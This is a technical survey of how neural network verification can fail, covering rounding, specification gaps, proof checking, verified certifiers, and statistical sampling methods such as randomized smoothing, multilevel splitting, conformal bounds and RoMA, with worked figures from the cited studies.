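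Rounding complicates even the check of a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If that output misses the specification by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how a program does the arithmetic.

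### Gaps in the specification and the surroundings

The best evidence on the remaining causes comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, for instance to keep copies of a database in agreement. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

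| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The "shim layer" is the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Most of its bugs came from false assumptions about them. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one read would return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old data, and a lost one could permanently hide an update from some users. These failures don't contradict Chapar's proof, because it applied only to reliable networks.

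IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so a system could satisfy it and still carry out a duplicated request twice. Two of the tool bugs were arguably more serious, because they could cause IronFleet's verification framework to accept incorrect programs.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Such protocols are notoriously difficult to get right, and mature unverified systems have many known bugs in theirs. The proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. The bugs were in the surrounding specifications, tools and connecting code, which usually amounted to a few hundred lines, compared with 20,000 to 54,000 for each whole system.

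The study covers only three research prototypes. Because it focused on source code and specifications, it may also have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to the comparison with unverified systems. He argued that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The bug counts can't show which one does.

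A neural network in an aircraft or a car also depends on the code that turns sensor signals into its inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs about an intruder directly ahead apply only when the inputs describe an intruder directly ahead. If a faulty sensor reports that the intruder is off to one side, the network can satisfy the property and still give the pilot a no-conflict advisory.

### Fetzer's argument

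In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no amount of care could remove this kind of gap entirely. His article *Program Verification: The Very Idea* appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, and its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof about a program needs premises about what each instruction does.
2. For an abstract machine, these premises are true by definition, because they say what the machine is.
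3. For a physical machine, they are claims about cause and effect, which only observation can support and which may turn out to be false.
4. A proof about a program on a physical machine is therefore conditional. It shows what will happen if the machine behaves as the premises say.

Ten computer scientists responded angrily to the article in a joint letter to the journal, saying that Fetzer had distorted the aims and practice of verification. Other critics accepted the distinction between model and machine but did not think it was a particular weakness of verification, since engineers also calculate with idealised models of bridges and aircraft. Some replied that developers could narrow the gap by also verifying the compiler and the processor design, which would leave assumptions only about the lowest level of hardware. In *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), John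 Dobson and Brian Randell were concerned about the difference between what specialists knew about the limits of their proofs and what the public believed.

Fetzer's conclusion is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how large the gap is in practice. The bugs in Chapar and Verdi fit his argument, since they arose where premises about the network and the operating system were false. No bugs were found in the protocols themselves, which supports his critics, who thought conditional proofs were still worth having. A proof's value therefore depends on which premises remain unchecked, and several repairs are meant to reduce their number.

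### Proofs that a simple program can check

A user does not have to trust a complicated verifier if it produces a proof that a much simpler program can check. Some verifiers for ReLU networks can produce such proofs.

The hand proof for the two-neuron network shows how. In its second case, y = 1 − x and x is at least 0.5. To rule out an alarm there, the written proof only needs to tell the checker to add two inequalities:

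y > 0.6 and x ≥ 0.5, so y + x > 1.1

But the network's equation gives y + x = 1, so an alarm is impossible in this case. The checker does the addition in exact fractions, repeats the procedure for every other case and confirms that the cases cover all inputs. If a bug or a rounding error has made the verifier's search go wrong, the written proof fails the check, and the user gets no proof rather than a false one.

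Written versions of the ACAS Xu proofs would have been long, because they would have needed an entry for every case. A proof checker also does not test whether the equations represent the deployed network correctly, so it does not detect errors in the verifier's translation of the network or differences in how the deployed network rounds.

### Arithmetic that errs on the safe side

Sound rounding accounts for rounding error in the verifier's own arithmetic. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, the score for label A becomes a range from 1.00 to 1.02, which includes the result of either order of addition. The verifier correctly fails to prove that A beats a rival with a score of 1.00, because the range allows a tie.

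To cover the deployed network as well, the bounds must allow for how a particular chip and library do the calculation. Jia and Rinard warn that a faster algorithm or a lower-precision number format can invalidate the guarantee, and they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. Hardware that adds numbers in parallel makes this harder, because it may group the terms of one sum in a huge number of ways. Exact solvers, which calculate with fractions, do not avoid the problem, because their results hold for a network that also computes exactly. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supports this.

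Some shortcuts for dealing with rounding error are less reliable. Jia and Rinard reject proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the rounding error could exceed the difference. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight in their classifier by up to one part in a billion, which left its accuracy at 98.11% but upset the exact cancellation their backdoor relied on. On 98.3% of test pictures, the backdoor then either stopped working or became visible to the verifier. They offer this as a defence against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

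A more thorough solution is to quantise the network, which restricts its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps so that the program can calculate with whole numbers. If the numbers stay within range, a sum of whole numbers is the same in any order, so the verifier and the running network agree. When Jia and Rinard wrote, however, researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

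### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues replaced the faulty certifier with one whose code they verified. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that whenever the program returns "certified", every input within distance ε of the original gets the same label. The program calculates with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the certification itself.

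The work also exposed a flaw in how the original method calculates the Lipschitz bound. The method estimates how strongly each layer can stretch its input, and its estimates approach the true value from below. If the program stops early, the bound is too small and the certificate may be false. Tobler and colleagues switched to a method that approaches the value from above, so stopping early only makes the certification more conservative.

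On an MNIST network with 98.4% accuracy, the program certified 95.40% of the test pictures as both correctly labelled and robust at a distance of 0.3. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, and each output then took about 8 milliseconds to certify, which is fast enough to check new pictures as they arrive. CIFAR-10 was harder. Computing the bounds took 19 hours, and the program certified 35.95% of the pictures at a distance of 0.141, while the best unverified result for more advanced networks was 78.1%.

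On every network tested, the unverified program's figures were within 0.3 percentage points of the verified ones. The bugs in the old program therefore made little difference to ordinary networks, but they mattered when somebody prepared a network or an input to exploit them.

The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Users have to trust Dafny and a few mathematical facts that the researchers entered as axioms. The proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers, so rounding in the deployed network can invalidate a certificate. Tobler and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

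None of these repairs helps when a specification omits something or the environment breaks the proof's assumptions. To find such problems, Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that concentrates on the places where verified code meets unverified code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, but they designed it after finding them, so its success rate on a new system could well be lower.

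## Sampling methods that bound a failure rate

Sampling runs the actual program, so rounding errors and faults in the connecting code count as failures whenever they change the result on a sampled input. The tester does not need to know the network's structure, and the total running time depends only on how long one run takes and how many runs the method requires. However, the result applies to a failure rate under some distribution D and is not a guarantee for every input. Each method below relies on a different assumption for its guarantee.

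### Direct sampling

The simplest method is the one behind the rule of three: draw n independent perturbations, count the failures and compute an exact binomial bound. Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which limits how far the average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. If every quantity lies between 0 and 1, then at confidence 1 − α

true rate ≤ observed rate + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

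The square-root term stays the same even when the tester sees no failures. A bound of δ from a clean test therefore takes ln(1/α)/(2δ²) samples, compared with about ln(1/α)/δ for the exact bound. At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Tolerated failure rate δ | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding's inequality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million | 5,000 |

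When failures are rare, Hoeffding's inequality needs many more tests than the binomial formula to bound the failure rate. A pass-or-fail result with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and almost zero when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, so it allows for the largest variance. It is still useful for averages of scores, which the binomial formula cannot handle.

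The waste matters most when each sample takes a long time to compute. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) study networks that have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. They draw a set of weights, run a verifier on the resulting ordinary network, and record whether any input in a given region violates the property. Each verification can be slow. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the two-sided version of Hoeffding's formula requires about 18,400 draws. Cardelli and colleagues use Massart's tighter bounds, which depend on the failure rate. If an interim 99% confidence interval lies entirely below 1%, these bounds require only about 1,000 draws.

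Direct sampling assumes only that the draws are independent and come from D, which is easy to ensure for artificial noise.

### Tests that stop early

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, answers such questions with a stopping rule that the tester fixes in advance. Suppose that the tester wants to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with error probabilities of about 5% in both directions. After each run, the tester compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. The test then works out as follows:

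- After 326 clean runs, the tester accepts the lower rate.
- After two failures within the first 185 runs, the tester accepts the higher rate.
- After a single early failure, the tester needs 580 clean runs in total to accept the lower rate.

Unlike the fixed-size formula, Wald's rule allows for extra runs after a failure.

PROVERO, a program by Baluta and colleagues (2021), applies hypothesis testing to neural networks. The user chooses a threshold θ, a gap η and an error probability. The program returns "yes" if the failure rate is at most θ and "no" if it exceeds θ + η, and the chance that it is wrong is at most the chosen error probability. Either result is acceptable for rates in between, so a "yes" does not rule out a rate slightly above θ. The program begins with coarse tests, which need few samples, and runs finer ones only if those are inconclusive. It therefore finishes quickly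 when the failure rate is far from the threshold, but can need very many runs when the rate is close to it. The guarantee again requires independent draws from D.

### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

To show by direct sampling that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure. Multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission, breaks such a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

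The method needs a number s(x) that measures how close an input is to failure. For a classifier, s(x) is the best rival label's score minus the original label's score, so the input fails when s(x) reaches zero. With rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0, each event s ≥ L contains the next, and

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)]

If every factor is 0.1, nine factors are enough to reach one in a billion, and a modest sample can estimate each of them. The algorithm runs as follows:

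1. Draw N perturbations from D and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level so that the top 10% of the points reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions of survivors.

If no failure exists, the level may never reach zero, so the program stops and reports a rate of zero once the running product falls below a preset minimum.

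Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties were false and 328 were true. Splitting found violations of all the false properties and none of the true ones. Direct sampling, with ten billion draws per property, found no violations of eight false properties. Its upper bound of about three in ten billion may well have been correct for all eight, even though the properties were false. A run of splitting typically took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

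Splitting has no simple bound on its error after a finite number of samples. The estimate is unbiased if s has a continuous distribution and step 4 yields perfect draws from the part of D above the current level. In practice, the copies start from the same few points and may not spread out enough. If the failures lie in a small region with no early survivors nearby, all later samples descend from points far from the failures, and the estimate comes out too low or even zero. Repeating the procedure shows how much the estimate varies but does not reveal an error that all the runs share.

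Webb and colleagues found that splitting's estimates varied little over 30 runs and agreed closely with direct sampling wherever direct sampling was feasible, which for the collision network meant rates above roughly three in ten million. In another experiment they estimated rates as low as about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, far too low for direct sampling to confirm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using splitting because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Any failure that splitting finds is nevertheless certain, like any other counterexample. RoMA relies on a different assumption, that the network's confidence scores follow a normal distribution after a suitable transformation.

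### Conformal bounds on the output

Conformal inference uses the errors in one sample to bound the error on the next draw from the same distribution. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verification tool NNV, describes how the tool applies it.

The tester draws some inputs from the distribution D, runs the network on them, and computes the average and typical spread of each output number. The tester then draws m fresh inputs and scores each one by the largest deviation of any output number from its average, measured in units of that number's spread. The tester sorts these scores and chooses one near the top, which sets the size of a box around the average output. A new input from D very probably produces an output inside the box. If every output in the box gives the correct label, the label is stable with at least that probability.

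In VeriVITAL's worked example, the tester draws 100,000 inputs and takes the second-highest score. The box then contains more than 99.99% of future outputs, at a confidence level of 99.95%. The binomial formula gives the same answer. If the box missed 0.01% of the distribution, the tester would expect ten of the 100,000 draws to fall outside it, and the chance of seeing at most one outside would be

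e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10) ≈ 0.05%

The calculation needs no assumption about the network or the shape of D, but the future input must come from the same D as the calibration draws. The method's main drawback is that the tester has to repeat the calibration for every picture.

The box becomes far too loose for networks with many outputs. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so for a 256-by-512-pixel image with 19 classes it produces about 2.5 million scores. For these networks, NNV trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computes the small network's output range with a sound method, and uses conformal inference only to bound the difference between the two. The combined result is still statistical because it depends on that conformal bound.

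A violating input among the remaining 0.01% refutes local robustness but is consistent with a conformal guarantee, which may explain NNV's disputed CIFAR-100 results.

### Probabilities inside a verifier

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, obtain a probabilistic certificate without drawing any samples. They start from the linear lower bound that a verifier such as CROWN computes for the gap between the original label's score and a rival's. Let μ be the value of this bound at the undisturbed picture, and let A₁, …, A_n be its slopes, one for each pixel. In the worst case, every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the bound by ε(|A₁| + … + |A_n|). If the pixels instead vary independently and symmetrically, most of their effects cancel. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

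Pr[the rival overtakes] ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²(A₁² + … + A_n²)) )

Weng and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which this probability is at most 0.01%. The table shows the average increase, over ten pictures, in the size of the perturbation they could certify by allowing that 0.01%.

| Network | ε, worst case | ε, 99.99% of noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
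| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

With an older, looser method of bounding the ReLUs, the gain on both CIFAR-10 networks was only 1.6%. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network raises ε only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The looseness of the linear bounds seems to limit these certificates much more than the required probability does.

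The paper calls 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a probability over the noise, 1 − δ with δ = 0.01%. The calculation involves no sampling error and therefore no α. Its guarantee depends on the pixels varying independently, but a shadow or a blurred lens would change many neighbouring pixels together.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling within the verifier. A sound verifier computes a range for each neuron's sum that holds for every input in the ball. This method instead uses the smallest and largest sums observed on random inputs. The narrower ranges produce tighter final bounds, and the certified perturbation sizes were up to 3.31 times PROVEN's. However, the guarantee for these larger sizes is weaker because the sampled ranges can miss the inputs that cause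 a failure.

To cover a fraction R of the ball with probability ψ, Marzari and colleagues use n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) samples, which is the zero-failure formula in different notation. For 99% coverage with 95% probability, it gives 299. That is correct for one end of a range, but they estimate both ends from the same sample, which requires 473 by the standard result. With a single draw, the range is one point and covers practically nothing, yet the formula still gives it a positive probability of success. Even with enough samples, the coverage guarantee does not limit how far a neuron's value can fall outside its range on the missed inputs, so the researchers add results from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

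### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier itself, in such a way that sampling can support a worst-case claim. The developer starts with any network f and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. To label a picture x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy picture:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[f(x + noise) = c]

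Suppose that f gives label A to the noisy picture with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every picture within Euclidean distance R of x, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A probability of 84% gives a radius of about σ, and 97.7% gives about 2σ.

The proof considers an attacker who moves the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy pictures moves by the same distance. All that the developer knows about f is that at least a share p of the original cloud has label A. The theorem therefore needs the smallest share of the shifted cloud that could still have label A. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with A on the side that the cloud is leaving. Label A's share of the shifted cloud is then

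Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument requires no assumptions about f, so it applies to networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius is possible without more information about f.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most frequent label as the candidate A.
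2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. Compute the exact one-sided lower limit on p from this count, with α = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it as p in the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because the most frequent label in the first one may have been the most frequent only by chance. If f gives label A to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit on p is about 0.989, and the radius is 2.29σ. If p were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ.

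Even a perfect count leaves the radius limited. If all n copies get label A, the lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, so that

p = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931

and R ≈ 3.81σ. The same cap applies to a network that gives every possible picture the label A, although its true radius is infinite. Doubling the sample raises the cap only to 3.98σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

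Developers who need a larger radius therefore increase σ, but then f has to recognise noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues report this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without perturbation | Radius R | Certified accuracy at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

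A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing all of them by 8 steps gives a distance of about 12. The certified radii are therefore small compared with the per-pixel perturbations common in robustness research. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, and the researchers used only 500 test pictures. With that sample size, the 95% interval around the 49% runs from about 44.5% to 53.5%.

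Smoothing combines formal proof with statistical evidence. Its claim covers every perturbation within the radius, including any chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the network. The claim is still statistical, because the estimated lower limit on p may be too high. The probability of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each picture, so certifying 10,000 pictures would produce at most ten false certificates on average. The distribution D is the weakest assumption in most sampling methods, but it is not in doubt here because the developer generates the noise as part of the classifier.

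The certificate applies to the smoothed network g, not the original network f. Conformal inference gives a guarantee about f itself, which VeriVITAL counts as an advantage, though the paper acknowledges that smoothing, unlike conformal inference, protects against the worst input.

Predicting with g also requires sampling. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of the pictures because no label was far enough ahead. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius, where barely more than half of the noisy copies get label A.

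### From one picture to a population

Most of these certificates concern perturbations of a single picture. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) note in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that methods such as multilevel splitting and PROVERO give no guarantee for new pictures. Their own method bounds a failure rate over the pictures themselves. They draw pictures independently from the data distribution. For each one, they record the network's confidence score and the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. This distance comes from a "robustness oracle", which can be a verifier or a program that searches for adversarial examples.

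Suppose a developer wants to claim that pictures with a confidence score of at least κ are robust up to a distance ρ. A counterexample is a picture that scores at least κ but is not robust up to ρ. If a large enough sample contains no counterexamples, the developer can conclude with confidence 1 − α that they make up less than δ of the distribution.

The zero-failure formula would give the sample size for one pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance. Blohm and colleagues want the claim to hold for all pairs at once, so that a user can choose a pair after seeing the data. They use a construction from geometry called an ε-net, which is a sample with at least one point in every region of a certain type whose probability is at least ε. Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation size, and the regions are corners of a two-dimensional chart of score against distance. The sample must be larger than for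 a single pair, but its size does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or parameters.

The user can bound the share of counterexamples among confident predictions by dividing δ by the fraction of all predictions that are confident. If δ is 0.1% and at least 10% of pictures reach the score κ, fewer than 1% of those confident predictions are counterexamples.

The guarantee depends on the data distribution and on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues extend the theorem to a deployment distribution that differs from the sampled one by a known amount. But if the probability of an event can differ by up to one percentage point between the two, a bound of 0.1% rises to 1.1%. Verifiers are too slow for large networks, so in practice the user has to use an attack program as the oracle. When the program misses the nearest adversarial example, the recorded distance is too large, and the certificate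 applies only to resistance against that program, not against every attacker.

*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, also combines a worst-case check of each picture with statistics over many pictures. If a tester tolerates failures on, for example, 5% of correctly labelled pictures, the robustness margin is the largest perturbation size ε that the other 95% withstand. Certified accuracy, by contrast, is the share of pictures that pass at a fixed ε. To estimate the margin, the tester uses a verifier to find the largest safe perturbation for each picture in a sample, then estimates the 5% quantile of these values.

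Kielhöfer and colleagues compare two confidence intervals for this quantile. The first makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and needed at least 200 pictures to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. The second assumes the values follow a log-normal distribution and needed about 100. The first method was of little use with fewer than 20 pictures, because the smallest of n values is a valid 95% lower limit on the 5% quantile only if 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 59 pictures.

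The log-normal assumption greatly reduces the verification needed, but a safety claim is likely to require a failure rate far below 5%. At 0.1%, a test without the assumption would need 2,995 pictures. With only 100 pictures, the result would depend almost entirely on whether the log-normal curve still fits in a range with no data.

### Random noise and searching attackers

Failures can be easy to find even when the failure rate under random noise is very low. The reason is clearest for a linear classifier. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture has the same influence on the gap between the scores of two labels, and that an attacker may change each number by up to ε. Changing one number by ε in the harmful direction lowers the gap by one unit, so changing all of them lowers it by 3,072. If the gap is 1,536 units, the attacker needs only half of the permitted change to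 make the labels tie.

Under uniform random noise of up to ε, the 3,072 effects mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 32 units, and the gap is 48 times that. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the label changes is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so a tester sampling this noise would almost certainly never see a failure. Every bound the tester computed on the failure rate under random noise would be correct, but the attacker could still change the label on the first attempt by moving each number in the direction that lowers the gap.

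Trained networks are not linear, but the ResNet-18 in *PRBench* likewise withstood most random noise and failed completely under attack. Some standards therefore treat the two problems separately. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes one, DIN SPEC 92001-2, which distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks (adversarial robustness) from robustness to unintended changes in the data (corruption robustness).

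Cardelli and colleagues say that statistical approaches that assume an input distribution may be unsuitable for safety-critical uses, which typically require a worst-case analysis. This goes too far for benign disturbances such as dust and sensor noise. Webb and colleagues defend their method for such cases and for networks too large to verify, but accept that with a capable attacker, the distance to the nearest failure can matter more than how common failures are. They add that the failing inputs may form a set with probability zero under the input distribution D, in which case random sampling would almost surely never find one.

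## Sampling estimates checked against exact counts

Nobody knows the true failure rate of a large network, so sampling estimates are hard to check. For a network with a few inputs and a few dozen neurons, a program can compute the true rate, and researchers can compare the estimate with it. They have done this for RoMA, a method that tries to estimate very low failure rates from a modest sample by fitting a curve to the network's scores.

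### How RoMA fits a curve

Instead of counting failures, RoMA measures how close each run came to one. For a single picture, it works as follows:

1. Draw about 1,000 random perturbations of up to size ε and run the network on each.
2. From each run, record the highest confidence score of any wrong label, which is normally the runner-up's score.
3. Apply the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far a sample departs from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with extra weight on the tails.
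4. If the scores fail the test, apply a Box–Cox transformation and test again. If they fail again, stop without an answer.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and read off the normal curve the probability that a score exceeds the failure threshold.

The Box–Cox transformation replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln s if λ is zero. Software chooses the λ that brings the distribution of the transformed scores closest to normal.

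In one example from *RoMA*, the wrong-label scores for perturbed versions of a CIFAR-10 picture had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The failure threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an estimated robustness of about 96%. This estimate depends heavily on the threshold. The scores of all labels add up to 1, so any wrong label that scores above 0.5 is the network's prediction, and on the fitted curve this happens for about 49% of perturbations. RoMA does not count most of these errors as failures because the network makes them with low confidence, and a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low.

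The raw scores are rarely normally distributed. Only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed the normality test without a transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave an answer for about 90% of the images at ε = 0.04, and for 82% of the runs in an experiment with several perturbation sizes.

No normality test can guarantee sound results, although *RoMA* claims that the Anderson–Darling test does. A pass means only that the sample showed no clear departure from normality, and departures are harder to detect in small samples. Confidence scores also cannot exceed 1, whereas a normal curve has no upper limit, so the normal model is at best an approximation, even after the transformation.

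### gRoMA and its error bound

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from one picture to a whole category, such as ships. It samples pictures from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network labels correctly, and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that this average differs from the true average by more than five percentage points.

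They tested 100 pictures per category on a DenseNet, an image network with about 800,000 parameters. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, whose pictures all showed one type of airliner. In every category, they put the probability that the error exceeded five points at less than 0.16%.

For values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with 100 pictures limits the chance of overstating the average by more than 0.05 only to 61%. Levy and colleagues used a narrower range, five standard deviations on either side of the mean, which they justified by assuming a normal distribution. Their bound is therefore not distribution-free, unlike Hoeffding's inequality itself.

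The assumption of a normal distribution is hard to believe for values that cluster just below 100%. In *RoMA*'s results for trucks, on a different network, the average was 99.39% and the standard deviation was 4.26 points. A normal distribution with that average and standard deviation would put 44% of the pictures above 100%. Without the assumption, a one-sided margin of five points at 95% confidence requires about 600 pictures, which is still far too wide a margin to separate categories that differ by 0.4 points.

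### Counting violations exactly

A counterexample shows that a property is false, but not how often it fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines a counting version of verification, where the goal is to find the violation rate, meaning the share of the input set that violates the property. This rate equals the failure rate when every input in the set is equally likely.

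The Exact Count algorithm uses a verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. The whole region is safe if no input violates the property, and unsafe if none satisfies it. If the region contains both kinds of input, the algorithm halves it and checks each half.

In the two-neuron network from the hand proof, x = 0.5 was a counterexample with the alarm threshold at 0.4. Every x between 0.4 and 0.6 triggers the alarm at that threshold, so the violation rate on the range from −1 to 1 is 10%. Five rounds of halving place this rate between 6.25% and 12.5%. The pieces containing 0.4 and 0.6 always include both violating and safe inputs, however often they are halved, so the algorithm has to stop at a fixed resolution, such as 0.001.

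The border between safe and unsafe inputs is two points with one input but a surface with five, and covering that surface can take an enormous number of small boxes, each verified separately. Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of finding one violation. They used the same translation from 3-SAT as Katz and colleagues, in which each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input.

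For larger networks they offer CountingProVe, which produces limits on the violation rate instead of an exact value. It repeatedly cuts the input set in two and keeps one part at random until Exact Count can handle what remains. It then doubles the count once for every cut. Each violation had an even chance of surviving each cut, so the result is right on average. The program shrinks this result slightly, repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the smallest value as a lower limit. The chance that all 350 values are too high is at most 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. (Both limits hold together with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% in the paper.)

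These guarantees are probabilistic but need no assumption about the network's scores. However, they can be slow to compute. For an ACAS Xu property that has no violations, CountingProVe took 215 minutes to show that the violation rate was below 2.26%. A little over 200 random draws without a violation would have given the same upper limit at the same confidence.

### RoMA against Exact Count

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) reimplemented Exact Count and compared it with RoMA on networks from the 2023 study. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The table shows their robustness scores converted to violation rates.

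| Inputs | Exact violation rate | RoMA's estimate | Error in points | Exact Count, minutes | RoMA, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 | 44 | 8 |
| 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 | 62 | 8 |
| 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 | 59 | 7 |

The largest error was 1.0 percentage point, and the two largest errors both made the network look safer than it was. Exact Count was faster on two of the six networks. Exact Count's results vary a little between implementations. Marzari and colleagues had reported 55.22% for the second network, perhaps because they used a different grid.

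Exact Count timed out on a network with ten inputs and on all five ACAS Xu networks, so there is no ground truth for these. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes RoMA for regulatory certification, nevertheless cites ACAS Xu as an example of a small network for which exact calculation was possible.

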